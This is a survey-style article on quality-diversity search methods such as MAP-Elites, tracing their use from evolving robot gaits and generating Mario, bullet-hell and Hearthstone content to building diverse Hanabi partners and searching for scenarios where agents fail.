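# From Game Level Generation to Failure Testing: Quality-Diversity Search for Robots and Learned Policies

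## Quality-diversity search and its first uses

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that return many good solutions to a problem, each different from the others in ways the user has chosen. An ordinary optimiser returns one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the aim as a collection of solutions "individually high-performing and collectively diverse". Researchers who breed computer programs by imitating natural selection worked out the idea around 2011, on simulated creatures and then on walking robots. Game researchers took it up to generate varied levels and varied artificial players. From about 2020 some of the same people turned it on robots and on learned policies, to find the varied situations in which these fail. (A policy is the rule, programmed or learned, by which an agent chooses its actions.)

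### Generated game content

The games research in this history falls under procedural content generation, which Yannakakis and Togelius (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Games*, define as "the creation of new game content automatically, through algorithmic means". In their 2011 survey, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues counted terrain, levels, quests, rules and weapons as content but excluded the behaviour of computer-controlled characters, which Yannakakis and Togelius now include.

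Video games were generating content before researchers studied the practice. *Rogue* (1980) generated its dungeons and *Elite* (1984) its star systems, which Khalifa, Gallotta and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark*, attribute to a wish for scale and replay value on weak hardware. Such generators can produce broken content, and *Runtime Evaluation of Procedural Content Generation in an Endless Runner Game* (2026) lists levels that are unsolvable, poorly balanced or technically invalid. They can also produce the same thing over and over. Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity*, attribute much of the players' backlash against *No Man's Sky* (2016) to generated worlds that all felt alike.

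A search that tries thousands of levels can't have people play each one, so a program often plays them instead. A level is "playable" if someone can complete it, which in practice usually means that a chosen program did complete it or that the level meets formal constraints, such as having a reachable exit. If 20 of 100 generated Mario levels are playable, Khalifa and colleagues score the generator's quality at 20%. They treat the number of enemies as the designer's choice, not a condition of playability. Quality-diversity search makes a similar distinction, since it tries to maximize one quantity while spreading its solutions across the range of others.

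### How MAP-Elites works

The objective is the quantity that the search tries to maximise, and the measures are the dimensions along which solutions should vary. Older papers call the objective "fitness" and a measure a "behaviour characteristic" or "feature". Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, describes a search over Mario levels in which the objective is the percentage of a level that a path-finding program completes, and the measures are the number of enemies and the number of sky tiles.

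A solution θ is a list of numbers that describes, say, a level. The objective f(θ) is a single number, and the measures m(θ) are a short list of numbers. Ideally, the search would find, for every possible combination s of measure values, the θ with m(θ) = s and the highest f(θ). Because measures can vary continuously, this would need infinite memory, as *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) points out. The usual algorithms therefore divide the measure space into M cells, keep one solution per cell, and try to maximize the sum f(θ₁) + … + f(θ_M). The cells and their contents form the archive, and the solution currently in a cell is its elite.

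MAP-Elites is the basic algorithm for filling an archive. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set it out as a short loop:

1. Generate some random solutions, evaluate them, and put each in the cell that its measures point to. Where two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Alter the copy at random, or mix it with another elite.
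4. Evaluate the result, recording its objective and its measures.
5. If its cell is empty, or holds something with a lower objective, the newcomer takes the cell. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

The altered copy often lands in a different cell from its parent. For example, a crowded level with three enemies removed belongs in another cell, where it may score higher than the level already there. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites in one experiment and found that the lines of descent crossed large parts of the archive, so solutions of one kind had served as stepping stones to very different ones. *DEI* (2026), in which the solutions are small programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer memory, still calls MAP-Elites "the canonical QD algorithm".

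MAP-Elites compares each candidate only with the current holder of one cell, rather than with all other candidates as a single-winner optimiser does, so a slow robot survives if it is the fastest of its height and weight. Mouret and Clune examined the trade-offs using simulated soft robots assembled from blocks. The objective was the distance covered in ten simulated seconds, and the measures were the share of stiff "bone" in the body and the share of the available space that the body filled. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled far more of the 128-by-128 grid than two conventional evolutionary algorithms, one of which also rewarded diversity. The speed of the single fastest robot did not differ significantly between methods. In the few cells the conventional algorithms reached, their robots came closer to the best that any run had found for that cell, presumably because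 all their evaluations were concentrated there. Only five to eight runs per method had finished, and Mouret and Clune call all their data preliminary, so I wouldn't rely on the size of the differences. But the algorithm's design would lead one to expect it to cover more cells and optimise each one less.

One alternative to MAP-Elites is to generate a million levels at random and sort them into cells, but random solutions bunch together. Nikolaidis gives the example of objects scattered at random in a room, with the mean distance between them as the measure. Nearly every scene comes out close to the average, and scenes with all the objects close together or far apart almost never occur. MAP-Elites can reach the cells for these rare scenes in small steps, from elites that lie nearer and nearer to them. Mouret and Clune also evolved small neural networks to detect patterns on an eight-pixel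 retina. MAP-Elites filled the most cells, and random sampling filled more than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, which kept breeding from its current best solutions.

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. Mouret and Clune count only the cells that some solution could fill, but usually nobody knows in advance how many there are. A cell may be empty because no such solution exists (physics may rule out a robot of a certain height and weight) or because the search failed to find one. A filled cell may also hold a poor solution.

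For that reason, *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) uses the QD-score, the sum of the objective values of all the elites. In one test, simulated robots drove through a maze, and the measures recorded which of four directions a robot mostly faced in each fifth of its run, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. Solving the maze earned 1,000 points, so a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. In three of twenty runs, MAP-Elites filled every cell but scored only between 421,000 and 791,000, because many cells held robots that never left a dead end near the start. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) still calls the QD-score the traditional performance measure. Because the score is a sum, it grows with the number of cells, so two scores are comparable only on the same grid.

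### Origins in evolutionary robotics

Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* that when simulated creatures evolve by competing to travel furthest, they soon converge on whichever body plan the simulator favours. In nature, they argue, bacteria do not compete directly with bears. An earlier technique, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for being different from previous ones, but when difference is measured by body shape, it produces many creatures that can't move.

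Their solution gave each creature two main scores: how much it differed from its 15 nearest neighbours in height, mass and number of active joints, and how many of those neighbours it travelled farther than. A typical run produced a one-legged hopper, a crab-like creature and several quadrupeds. The method did better across the range of body types than the three alternatives they tried, though combining novelty with open competition among all creatures produced the creature that travelled farthest. Pugh and colleagues consider the neighbour-based method perhaps the first true quality-diversity algorithm. MAP-Elites later replaced the shifting neighbourhoods with a fixed grid, which is simpler to run and interpret.

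The best-known early use of that grid was on a physical robot. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage that its builders had not foreseen. They first ran MAP-Elites in simulation, with walking speed as the objective and the share of time each leg touches the ground as the six measures. Dividing each measure into five steps gives 15,625 cells, and the search filled about 13,000 of them (roughly 83%) with gaits.

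Once damaged, the robot tries the gait that looks most promising and measures its speed. A statistical model then revises the predictions for similar gaits, and the robot repeats the process until a gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed the model still predicts. With a leg shortened, unpowered or missing, or with two legs gone, this took about a minute and eight trials at the median. The recovered gaits moved the damaged robot at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for a standard hand-designed gait. The same kind of trial-and-error search found nothing that worked when it was run without the archive, directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait. The archive's variety was useful because it included gaits that hardly used the middle left leg, and some of these still worked well after the robot lost that leg.

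The search for failures also predates the work on games. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran MAP-Elites against image classifiers. The archive had one cell for each of the classifier's 1,000 object classes, and the objective was the classifier's confidence that an image belonged to that class. After 5,000 generations of evolving regular patterns, the median confidence was 88%, similar to the figure for natural photographs. Many images exceeded 99.99%, yet people could not recognise the images the search produced. Later researchers who used quality-diversity search to find robot failures were therefore partly returning to its earlier uses.

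The fooling images count as errors because a person can see that such an image is not a starfish. It is harder to tell whether a failure in a game level or a robot task is the agent's fault.

### Three levels, scored twice

Levels for a Mario-like game can be sorted into three cells by one measure, the number of enemies. Each cell holds one level, and a program plays all three. A designer scores a level by how much of it the program completes, while a tester looking for where the program fails scores it by how much remains uncompleted.

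| Level | Completed by the program | Designer's score | Tester's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few enemies | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Some enemies | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Many enemies | 0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| QD-score | | 1.6 | 1.4 |

Coverage is complete whether the levels are scored for a designer or a tester. The designer's worst level adds no more to the designer's sum of scores than an empty cell would, but the same level is the most useful one for the tester.

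Nikolaidis includes this reversal in his general scheme by letting the objective be either task performance or its negative. He applies the scheme to scenarios, which are test situations that consist of an environment and, where relevant, the behaviour of the people or other agents in it. In his example, a robot arm puts a pot back on the stove after the user has emptied it. One day the user forgets to pour out the boiling water, the stove is far from the sink, and the arm drops the pot while fully extended. This scenario scores high when the objective is the negative of performance, so it fills the cell for an inattentive user and a distant stove.

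During a search, the reversal also changes which levels the archive keeps. Suppose both searches find a second level with few enemies, where the program falls into a wide gap after 10% of the course. The designer's search discards this level because its score of 0.1 is lower than the easy level's 1.0. The tester's search scores it 0.9 and replaces the easy level with it. If both searches run long enough, the two archives may have almost no levels in common, even though they use the same grid.

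If a wall from floor to ceiling blocked the level with many enemies, nobody could get past it. This would do the designer little harm, because the level would score 0 and the first level of that kind in which the program made any progress would replace it. For the tester, the same level would score 1.0, the maximum. MAP-Elites replaces an elite only when a newcomer scores higher, so the impossible level would stay in the archive permanently, even if the search later found a level where the program fails completely at a jump that most children could make.

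The designer could also use the program's success as proof that a level was playable. The tester has no such proof for the highest-scoring levels, because those are the ones where the program fails. One alternative is to use formal constraints, like those game researchers built into their generators. Another is to use a reference solver, a second agent or planner whose success counts as evidence that the scenario is solvable, meaning that some specified agent could have succeeded. The kitchen scenarios also have to be checked, because a randomly placed pot may be beyond the arm's reach, and a robot that fails to lift it has made no mistake. The choice of solver matters too, because a planner that sees the whole map may clear a level that defeats every player who sees one screen at a time.

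## Bullet patterns and Mario scenes: what counted as a playable level

A level that nobody can finish is useless in a game, however good it looks. In their 2019 survey, Gravina and colleagues attribute this to games being an "ergodic" medium, a term from literary theory for works that take effort to get through. If players can't reach the exit of a dungeon, they never see what comes after it. Sameness, which players complained about in *No Man's Sky*, harms a game more gradually, as players tire of it.

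The survey's table lists ten quality-diversity generators, for content as varied as weapons, spaceships and dungeons. Seven rely on hard constraints, mostly to keep the content playable. Whether a player can finish a level looks more like a yes-or-no question than whether the level is fun, which is a matter of degree and taste. Researchers needed an algorithm that could satisfy yes-or-no requirements while filling an archive.

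### Constrained MAP-Elites

Plain MAP-Elites discards a broken level as soon as a better one turns up in its cell, even if the broken level is nearly playable. For example, a scene might have five enemies and interesting terrain, but a gap one tile too wide to jump. The search could fix this with one small change if it kept the scene.

Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Talakat*, introduced a version that keeps such near misses. It borrows the idea of keeping two groups of solutions from an older genetic algorithm, FI-2Pop, and puts a pair of groups in each cell of the archive. The feasible solutions meet every hard requirement and compete on the objective. The infeasible ones break at least one requirement and compete on a separate score meant to push them towards feasibility. The loop of selecting, altering and evaluating stays much the same. A new solution's measures determine its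 cell and the requirements determine its group, so a child can land in a different cell from its parents, a different group, or both. When a cell overflows, the algorithm drops the worst solutions, starting with the infeasible ones.

The designer decides what counts as feasible. Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues (2019), in *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites*, built the algorithm into a dungeon editor, where a dungeon is feasible if paths lead from the first room to every floor tile of every room. The editor checks only for paths and no program plays the dungeon, so the check doesn't show whether a player would survive the enemies along the way.

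### Talakat: surviving the bullets

Talakat generates levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player steers a small figure through dense, moving patterns of bullets. Designers want these games to be punishing, but they can easily make a level impossible by accident. Testing by hand is awkward because only very skilled players can confirm that a very hard level is beatable, and few players are that skilled.

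A level is a short script that defines spawners, which are invisible objects that emit bullets or more spawners, and lists the points in a boss fight at which each spawner starts. Because spawners can emit spawners, a script can produce millions of them in a fraction of a second, and such scripts slowed a first attempt with plain MAP-Elites.

The two hard requirements address this problem and its opposite. The number of spawners must stay under a cap, and at least ten bullets must be on screen for more than half of the frames. Survival was the objective, not a requirement. A program played each level using A*, a standard search method that looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and the level's score rose with the time the program stayed alive. The boss loses one point of health per frame whatever the player does, so lasting to the end is the same as winning. A level in Talakat could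 therefore count as "feasible" even if it killed the program within seconds, and only a score of 100% meant the program had survived.

The three measures also came from the program's run. Entropy measures how often the player's movement changes, risk measures how many bullets come close to the player, and distribution measures how much of the screen the bullets occupy. Each is divided into eleven steps, which gives 1,331 cells.

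Khalifa and colleagues used nine versions of the game-playing program, combining three settings for dexterity with three for strategy. To lower its dexterity, they made the program repeat its actions for a random number of frames. To weaken its strategy, they cut its computing time per frame from 80 milliseconds to 60 or 40. They ran a separate 24-hour search for each version.

The searches with dexterous players found more survivable levels with high entropy, where the player has to keep changing direction. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that such levels are playable for a nimble player and too demanding for a clumsy one. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since it rests on what the searches with clumsy players failed to find in a day. Part of the difference may also arise because a program that must repeat its moves for several frames can't change direction often, so its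 runs will tend to show low entropy on any level.

Thinking time made no visible difference to the three measures, although Khalifa and colleagues thought the levels for strategic players looked as if they needed more planning. Survivable levels were about as common with crowded screens as with emptier ones, so distribution was a poor guide to difficulty. There was only one run per player, so effects are hard to separate from luck. The run with medium dexterity and medium thinking time found far fewer survivable levels than the others, and nobody could establish why.

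Talakat tied playability to a player with a specified hand speed and thinking time. The work on Mario mostly dropped this specification.

### Mario scenes built from slices

A year later, Khalifa, Green and colleagues applied constrained MAP-Elites to *Super Mario Bros.* in *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019). They wanted short scenes, about a screen wide, that would each give the player a chance to use particular moves, as a tutorial might. Each scene consists of 14 vertical slices from the original game's levels, with three slices of flat floor at each end. The pool contained 3,721 slices, 528 of them distinct.

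This time playability was a hard requirement. An A* program by Robin Baumgarten, which had won the first Mario AI competition in 2009, had to reach the end of the scene. If it failed, the scene went into the infeasible group, scored by the fraction of the distance the program had covered. Feasible scenes scored higher for simplicity, meaning fewer kinds of tile and fewer changes from one column to the next.

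The measures were eight yes-or-no facts about the program's run: whether Mario jumped, jumped high, jumped far, stomped on an enemy, killed one with a turtle's shell, collected a mushroom or collected a coin, and whether any enemy fell to its death. Game researchers call such events mechanics. The eight measures give 2⁸ = 256 cells.

Gravina and colleagues report that the search filled about 100 of the 256 cells on average over five runs, each with 1,000 rounds of 100 new scenes. At most 160 cells could be filled, because a high jump or a long jump also counts as a jump, which makes 96 of the combinations impossible. Other mechanics depend on one another too, so the actual limit may be lower.

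The scenes ranged from flat ground, where the program used no mechanics, to one where it used all eight. The measures record what the program did, which may differ from what the scene requires. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a player could cross the eight-mechanic scene along the top of the blocks without meeting an enemy. To guarantee that a scene required a mechanic, they would have needed a program that finds every way through, which they thought impractical even for Mario.

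### Mario scenes from a neural network

*Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network* (Fontaine, Liu and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) replaced the slices with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces examples, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training on 15 human-made levels, the first network could turn any list of 32 numbers into a scene 56 tiles wide, roughly in the style of those levels, so the search only had to vary the 32 numbers.

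Playability was again an objective rather than a requirement. A scene's score was the fraction of it that the A* program got through, and Fontaine and colleagues call a cell valid if its scene scores 1.0. As before, the program was the winner of the 2009 competition. Nikolaidis, a co-author, later used this setup to illustrate his general scheme for testing robots.

Fontaine and colleagues tried three sets of measures. The first counted enemies and "sky tiles", meaning blocks, coins and other objects above a certain height. The second used the eight mechanics from 2019. The third measured how much a scene's tile patterns differed from those of two human-made scenes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical distance.

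They ran five algorithms on each set. Random sampling fed random numbers to the network. CMA-ES, a strong optimiser for a single objective, repeatedly reshapes the distribution it samples from. They ran MAP-Elites in its plain form and in a "line" variant, which nudges each altered copy towards a second elite. CMA-ME combines CMA-ES with MAP-Elites, shifting its sampling towards empty cells and improvements on existing elites. Each algorithm ran 20 times on each set, for a total of 300 trials of 10,000 scenes each.

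The table gives the average share of cells each algorithm filled and, in brackets, the share of those filled cells whose scene the A* program completed.

| Algorithm | Enemies and sky tiles | Eight mechanics | Distance from two human scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 11.1% (75.3%) | 8.9% (79.7%) | 12.5% (40.8%) |
| CMA-ES | 8.0% (93.0%) | 8.3% (89.6%) | 7.5% (54.8%) |
| MAP-Elites | 19.4% (78.1%) | 8.8% (87.0%) | 15.5% (64.4%) |
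| MAP-Elites (line) | 18.9% (81.0%) | 8.2% (86.1%) | 15.4% (66.1%) |
| CMA-ME | 21.5% (76.1%) | 9.4% (84.0%) | 17.4% (63.7%) |

With enemies and sky tiles as the grid's axes, CMA-ME filled nearly twice as many cells as random sampling. Counting only completed scenes, it filled 16.35% of the whole grid, compared with 8.35% for random sampling. CMA-ES filled few cells, but most of its scenes were completable, as expected of an algorithm that optimises playability alone. The percentages look low partly because Fontaine and colleagues set the grid's ranges from the extremes that the algorithms had reached in a first run, and a scene with both 150 sky tiles and 25 enemies may not exist.

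They also asked whether people would notice the variety. In one online study, with 91 usable responses, participants watched videos of the program playing ten scenes and rated how hard each would be for a human. Scenes with more sky tiles and more enemies were rated harder, and sky tiles had a much stronger effect. Fontaine and colleagues suggest this was because the program mostly ignored the enemies and participants reported judging by how often and how far Mario jumped. In a similar study with 86 responses, participants rated how much each of ten scenes resembled the two human-made ones, and the ratings broadly followed the statistical distance.

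The measures correspond to differences that people can see, but nobody in either study played a scene. Raters watched a program that plays oddly and guessed how difficult the scenes would be for human players.

### Why the mechanics grid stayed so empty

Every algorithm covered less than 10% of the grid defined by the eight mechanics. CMA-ME covered 9.4%, or about 24 of 256 cells, and about 20 of those held completed scenes. A 2019 search over the same eight mechanics had filled about 100 cells.

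Fontaine and colleagues give two reasons for the poor result. First, the A* program heads for the right-hand edge as fast as it can and gives little weight to points, so it runs past coins. Second, the human-made levels used for training produced little variety in play. When the program played them, its runs covered only 20 of the 256 combinations and never collected a coin or a mushroom. At most 40 combinations are possible without coins and mushrooms, so the network had learned from a small part of the grid.

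Both studies used Baumgarten's program, so its speed can't explain the gap between them. They differed in where their scenes came from. The 2019 search could put any slice next to any other, so it could place a coin exactly where the program was going to run. The network tends to reproduce arrangements chosen by human designers, who expected players to wander off to collect things.

The 2019 search also evaluated ten times as many scenes per run (100,000), and its scenes were much shorter. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Random sampling filled 8.9% of the mechanics grid, almost as much as the best algorithm. This suggests that the limit was the network, the program or the budget, and that a better search algorithm would not have helped much.

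An empty cell in this grid means only that the search found no scene from this network in which this program, for instance, both collected a mushroom and stomped on an enemy. A Mario scene that allows a player to do both could still exist.

### Playable by whom?

In both Mario studies, a scene counted as playable if one particular program had finished it. Khalifa and colleagues called this program the "perfect agent" in 2019, but admitted that it wasn't perfect and could behave differently on repeated runs of the same scene.

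In *Mario Level Generation From Mechanics Using Scene Stitching*, Green, Mugrai and colleagues (2020) built full-length levels from a library of 1,691 scenes from the 2019 work. They counted a level as playable if the A* program completed it at the time of creation, then ran the program 20 more times on each level. The program won 52% of its runs on the original *Super Mario Bros* levels, which people can finish, and 10.75% on levels made by joining scenes at random, even though it had already completed each of those random levels once.

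One success proves that a Mario level can be finished, though perhaps with timing that no human could manage. A single failure is much weaker evidence that the level is impossible, since the run may just have gone badly.

Simpler checks can reject playable levels and approve unplayable ones. In *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators*, Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues (2026) generated levels for *Lode Runner*, a 1983 game about collecting gold. Their checking program looks for gold that the player can reach without digging holes, even though digging is one of the player's main tools. By this standard, only 22.67% of the game's own levels are playable. The program also ignores moving enemies and dead ends, so it may approve a level that no player could finish. Bhaumik and colleagues call their measure "perceived playability", which seems fair.

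A weak checker also affects what kinds of levels pass. *Mech-Elites* (Charity, Green and colleagues, 2020) ran constrained MAP-Elites on four more games, using a general game-playing program as the checker. In one of them, RealPortals, the player normally has to create portals to cross water. No program from the competition that supplied the checker could reliably win the game's standard levels. The search still filled 231 cells with feasible levels, mostly by leaving out the water. The player can win the level that triggered the most mechanics, 16 out of 35, by taking two steps to the right.

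In Plants, another of the games, the player has to hold off zombies for a fixed time. The feasibility formula gave partial credit for losing at close to a target time, and the search found an unwinnable level that counted as feasible.

The practice has not changed much since. In their 2025 benchmark, Khalifa and colleagues write that a generator meeting their criteria is good for "a specific hypothetical player", which for Mario is still an A* program. The criteria now go beyond completion and include intact pipes and few floating enemies. None of their three simple generators produced a Mario level that met all the criteria.

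When levels are made for entertainment, wrongly rejecting a good one does little harm, because the generator can produce thousands more. Wrong rejections matter more to a tester, who is interested in the levels that fail.

### Levels that an agent can't beat

Near the end of their survey, Gravina and colleagues suggested using quality-diversity search to debug and diagnose game-playing agents. They also thought it could make learned agents more general by generating varied levels that "can be validated to be playable but the agent can't beat them". They mentioned this only briefly, as future work, and ran no experiment. They also did not specify who or what would validate the levels, whereas the Mario studies had used the agent's own success as validation.

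They cite *Deceptive Games* (2018) for this. In it, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues tested programs on eleven levels where the obvious rewards lead a player away from the best result. They designed ten by hand and took the other, Butterflies, from an existing collection of games. In SisterSaviour, the player can kill three hostages for two points each or rescue them for one point each. Rescuing all three gives the player the power to defeat an enemy worth 14 points, while killing them leads to certain defeat. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine treats earns a point and the tenth kills the player.

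These traps exploit shortcuts that make agents good at ordinary games. An agent that looks only a few moves ahead takes the early points, and one that has learned a rule such as "treats are good" eats the tenth treat. Anderson and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited computing power would avoid these traps because it could consider every possible sequence of moves.

Anderson and colleagues ran 36 programs ten times on each level and counted how often they took what the researchers called the rational path, which usually meant reaching a score that only the better strategy allows. Of the 360 runs on each level, 235 took this path in the easier version of WaferThinMints, 14 in SisterSaviour, and only 4 in the first level of DeceptiZelda, where the more valuable exit lies beyond a corridor of enemies. The ranking of the programs changed from game to game. In Butterflies, the best program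 overall took the rational path in 2 of its 10 runs, while a crude greedy search, ranked 33rd overall, took it in 9. Anderson and colleagues conclude that difficulty depends partly on which program is playing, and that one could build a game to defeat any given program on their list. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) extended the tests to agents that learn by deep reinforcement learning.

At least one program took the rational path at least once in each of the eleven levels, which validates the levels to some extent. The failures are milder than the survey's phrase suggests. For example, a program that leaves DeceptiZelda by the safe exit wins the level but still counts as having missed the rational path. People designed these levels instead of generating them by search. Anderson and colleagues proposed evolving new games that would best distinguish between existing programs, but left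 that for future work.

Khalifa and colleagues had tried something close to an automatic version in the same 2019 study as the eight mechanics. They evolved Mario scenes that Baumgarten's program could finish but a limited copy of it could not. One limited copy couldn't run, another couldn't hold the jump button for long, and a third couldn't see enemies. If only the full program finished, the scene presumably required the missing ability.

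This worked well for the copies that had short jumps or couldn't see enemies. But the scene for the copy that couldn't run could be passed at walking pace. A winged turtle comes down near the start, and the player only has to wait for it to land. The copy set off at once and died underneath it. The scene therefore didn't teach running, but it would have been useful to a tester, because the level was playable and the program failed through its own mistake.

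## Card decks and artificial players: variety in agent behaviour

Khalifa and colleagues weakened the Mario program by hand, one ability at a time, to find scenes that would stop it. From 2019, other game researchers used quality-diversity search to produce this kind of variety in agent behaviour automatically. Their archives held strategies, such as decks for a card game, or complete artificial players. They usually wanted to learn about the game, for instance whether one card was too strong, or about how well an agent cooperates with unfamiliar partners.

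### Decks for Hearthstone

In *Hearthstone*, a two-player online card game, each player brings a deck of 30 cards and tries to reduce the opponent's health from 30 points to zero. Playing a card uses "mana", which is scarce early in the game, so a deck needs a mixture of cards that need little mana and cards that need more. In *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, Fontaine, Lee and colleagues (2019) searched the decks that can be built from the game's two original card sets, about 1.42 × 10³⁵ for each type of hero.

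A program that plans one turn at a time played the decks. It followed either an "aggro" strategy, which does damage as fast as possible, or a "control" strategy, which first tries to gain control of the board. The objective was the difference between the players' final health, summed over 200 games. This measure distinguishes a narrow defeat from a rout, which the simpler win rate would not.

The measures were the mean and variance of the cards' mana costs. A deck with a low mean is strongest in the early turns, and a high variance indicates a mix of low-cost and high-cost cards. Both measures can be calculated from the list of cards without playing a game. Fontaine and colleagues could therefore calculate how all possible decks are distributed over the two measures and compare the decks the search found with that distribution, which is rarely possible when the measures come from play.

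Evenly spaced cell boundaries would have worked badly here. They require a minimum and a maximum in advance, and decks aren't spread evenly between the two. The mean cost of 30 cards tends to fall near the middle, as does the mean distance between Nikolaidis's scattered objects. Many decks with different strategies would therefore compete for a few central cells, while many outer cells would stay empty or hold very unusual decks.

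The new variant, MAP-Elites with sliding boundaries, sorts all the decks found so far by mean cost and places the column boundaries so that each column spans an equal share of the decks, which is 5% with 20 columns. The algorithm does the same for variance and recalculates both sets of boundaries after every 100 new decks. The grid starts at 2 by 2 cells and grows in steps to 20 by 20.

The decks the search found covered the same range of means and variances as the set of all possible decks. But none of the three experiments compared moving boundaries with fixed ones, so the case for moving them rests mostly on the argument above. With moving boundaries, columns become narrow where decks are common and wide where they are rare, so a single cell at the edge may have to represent many unusual decks, which would be a drawback in a search for rare cases. Coverage also becomes harder to interpret,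 because the boundaries depend on what the search has already found.

### Cards that were too strong

Fontaine and colleagues evolved decks for hunter, paladin and warlock heroes with each of the two strategies, evaluating 10,000 decks per combination. Each run required two million simulated games. The best aggro decks had low mean costs, as human players would expect, and aggro decks with high mean costs did well only if their costs also varied widely. Strong control decks for the paladin and the warlock had a wide range of costs.

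The archive also helped test for overpowered cards. If a card keeps appearing in decks that the search has forced to be different, it is probably strong in many settings. The card Sunwalker appeared in 99% of the control paladin decks and Earthen Ring Farseer in 96.5% of the aggro hunter decks. For each combination of hero and strategy, Fontaine and colleagues weakened one such card and ran the search again. Four of the six weakened cards became much rarer. Sunwalker fell to 28.8% of decks after its attack was reduced by three.

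After Explosive Shot's cost went up by two, the share of control hunter decks containing it rose from 70% to 83%. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that the higher cost may have moved decks with the card into less contested cells. Or it may have prevented the program, which doesn't plan far ahead, from playing the card before there were enough enemies on the board to hit. If the second explanation is right, the card was stronger than it appeared in the first search, because the program was playing it too early. The way the program plays therefore affects how strong a card appears, just as it affected which Mario scenes counted as playable. Fontaine and colleagues say the main criticism of their method is that it depends on one game-playing program in this way.

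### Partners for Hanabi

*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by building five stacks in order, and may communicate only through hints about colour or number, each of which uses a shared token. Groups develop conventions about what a hint implies, which fail when a newcomer doesn't share them. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, therefore distinguish playing with a known partner from playing with strangers. Their learned agents scored 20 to 22 points with copies of themselves but only 0 to 5 with independently trained partners.

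Testing how well an agent plays with unfamiliar partners requires a pool of such partners. Designers can tailor their agents to a public pool, but nobody can reproduce results that depend on a secret one. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi*, proposed generating a new pool with MAP-Elites each time. Each agent was an ordered list of 15 rules, such as "discard your oldest card", drawn from a stock of 135, and it followed the first rule that applied. The search's objective was the agent's average score over 100 games with a copy of itself.

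The first measure, communicativeness, is how often an agent gives a hint on turns when a token is available. The second, risk aversion, is the average probability, given what the agent knows, that the cards it plays are playable. Dividing each measure into 20 steps gave 400 cells.

After a million candidates, the search had filled 326 cells. Playing with copies of themselves, these agents averaged 8.20. The best scored 20.51, hinting on just under half of its opportunities and usually playing cards that were likely to be right. Canaan and colleagues then paired every agent with every other for 400 games per pair, and the average fell to 6.64. Agents mostly did better with partners from nearby cells than with those from distant cells, though weak agents gained from a strong partner.

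A few agents that almost never gave hints were the best partners for ten others. Most of those ten had risk aversion below 0.1, meaning they tended to play cards they had reason to think were wrong. Canaan and colleagues suspect that such agents need information to pick a wrong card, so a partner that withholds hints keeps them from doing damage.

Two further runs of the search filled almost the same cells with different agents. Agents from the same cell in different runs chose the same action in only 58% of situations, but they scored 8.07 together, about the same as the 8.10 they scored with copies of themselves. The cell therefore predicted how well two agents would play together better than it predicted their individual actions.

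### Estimating a partner's style

In a follow-up, *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) tried to use the archive during play. They replaced risk aversion with information per play, which measures how much an agent knows about the colour and number of the cards it plays. A partner can calculate this from public information, whereas risk aversion depends partly on cards the partner can't see. Each new archive had 310 or 311 of its 400 cells filled.

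For each cell, Canaan and colleagues found which agent in the archive had scored best with the agent in that cell. Their adaptive agent observed its partner, estimated the partner's cell and played the matching strategy. They compared it with a version that was given the correct cell and another that always played the single strategy that worked best on average. Across all the archives, the version given the correct cell averaged 12.72 points, the fixed strategy 12.04 and the adaptive agent 10.35.

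The adaptive agent usually got the cell wrong. In a check on one version, its estimates were off by an average of 0.27 for information per play and 0.11 for communicativeness, while each cell was only 0.05 wide. Canaan and colleagues think the errors arose because they had recorded these measures while each agent played with a copy of itself. An agent that plays any card it considers likely enough to be right will know more about its cards when its partner gives good hints. The same rules therefore produce a different style with a different partner, so an agent's position in the archive describes both the agent and the partner it was measured with.

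### A team of playtesters

Guerrero-Romero, Lucas and Perez-Liebana proposed in *Using a Team of General AI Algorithms to Assist Game Design* (2018) that developers test games with a team of programs that pursue different goals. Guerrero-Romero and Perez-Liebana built such teams in *MAP-Elites to Generate a Team of Agents that Elicits Diverse Automated Gameplay* (2021). Their agents all used the same look-ahead search but differed in how much weight they gave to winning, exploring, interacting with new objects, killing monsters and collecting items. MAP-Elites evolved these weights.

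The possible measures included winning, score, kills, items and the share of the map explored. The objective was to end the game quickly, whatever the result, because testing with fast agents takes less time. An agent that dies early can therefore displace one with similar statistics that survives longer. Guerrero-Romero and Perez-Liebana considered speed less important than variety.

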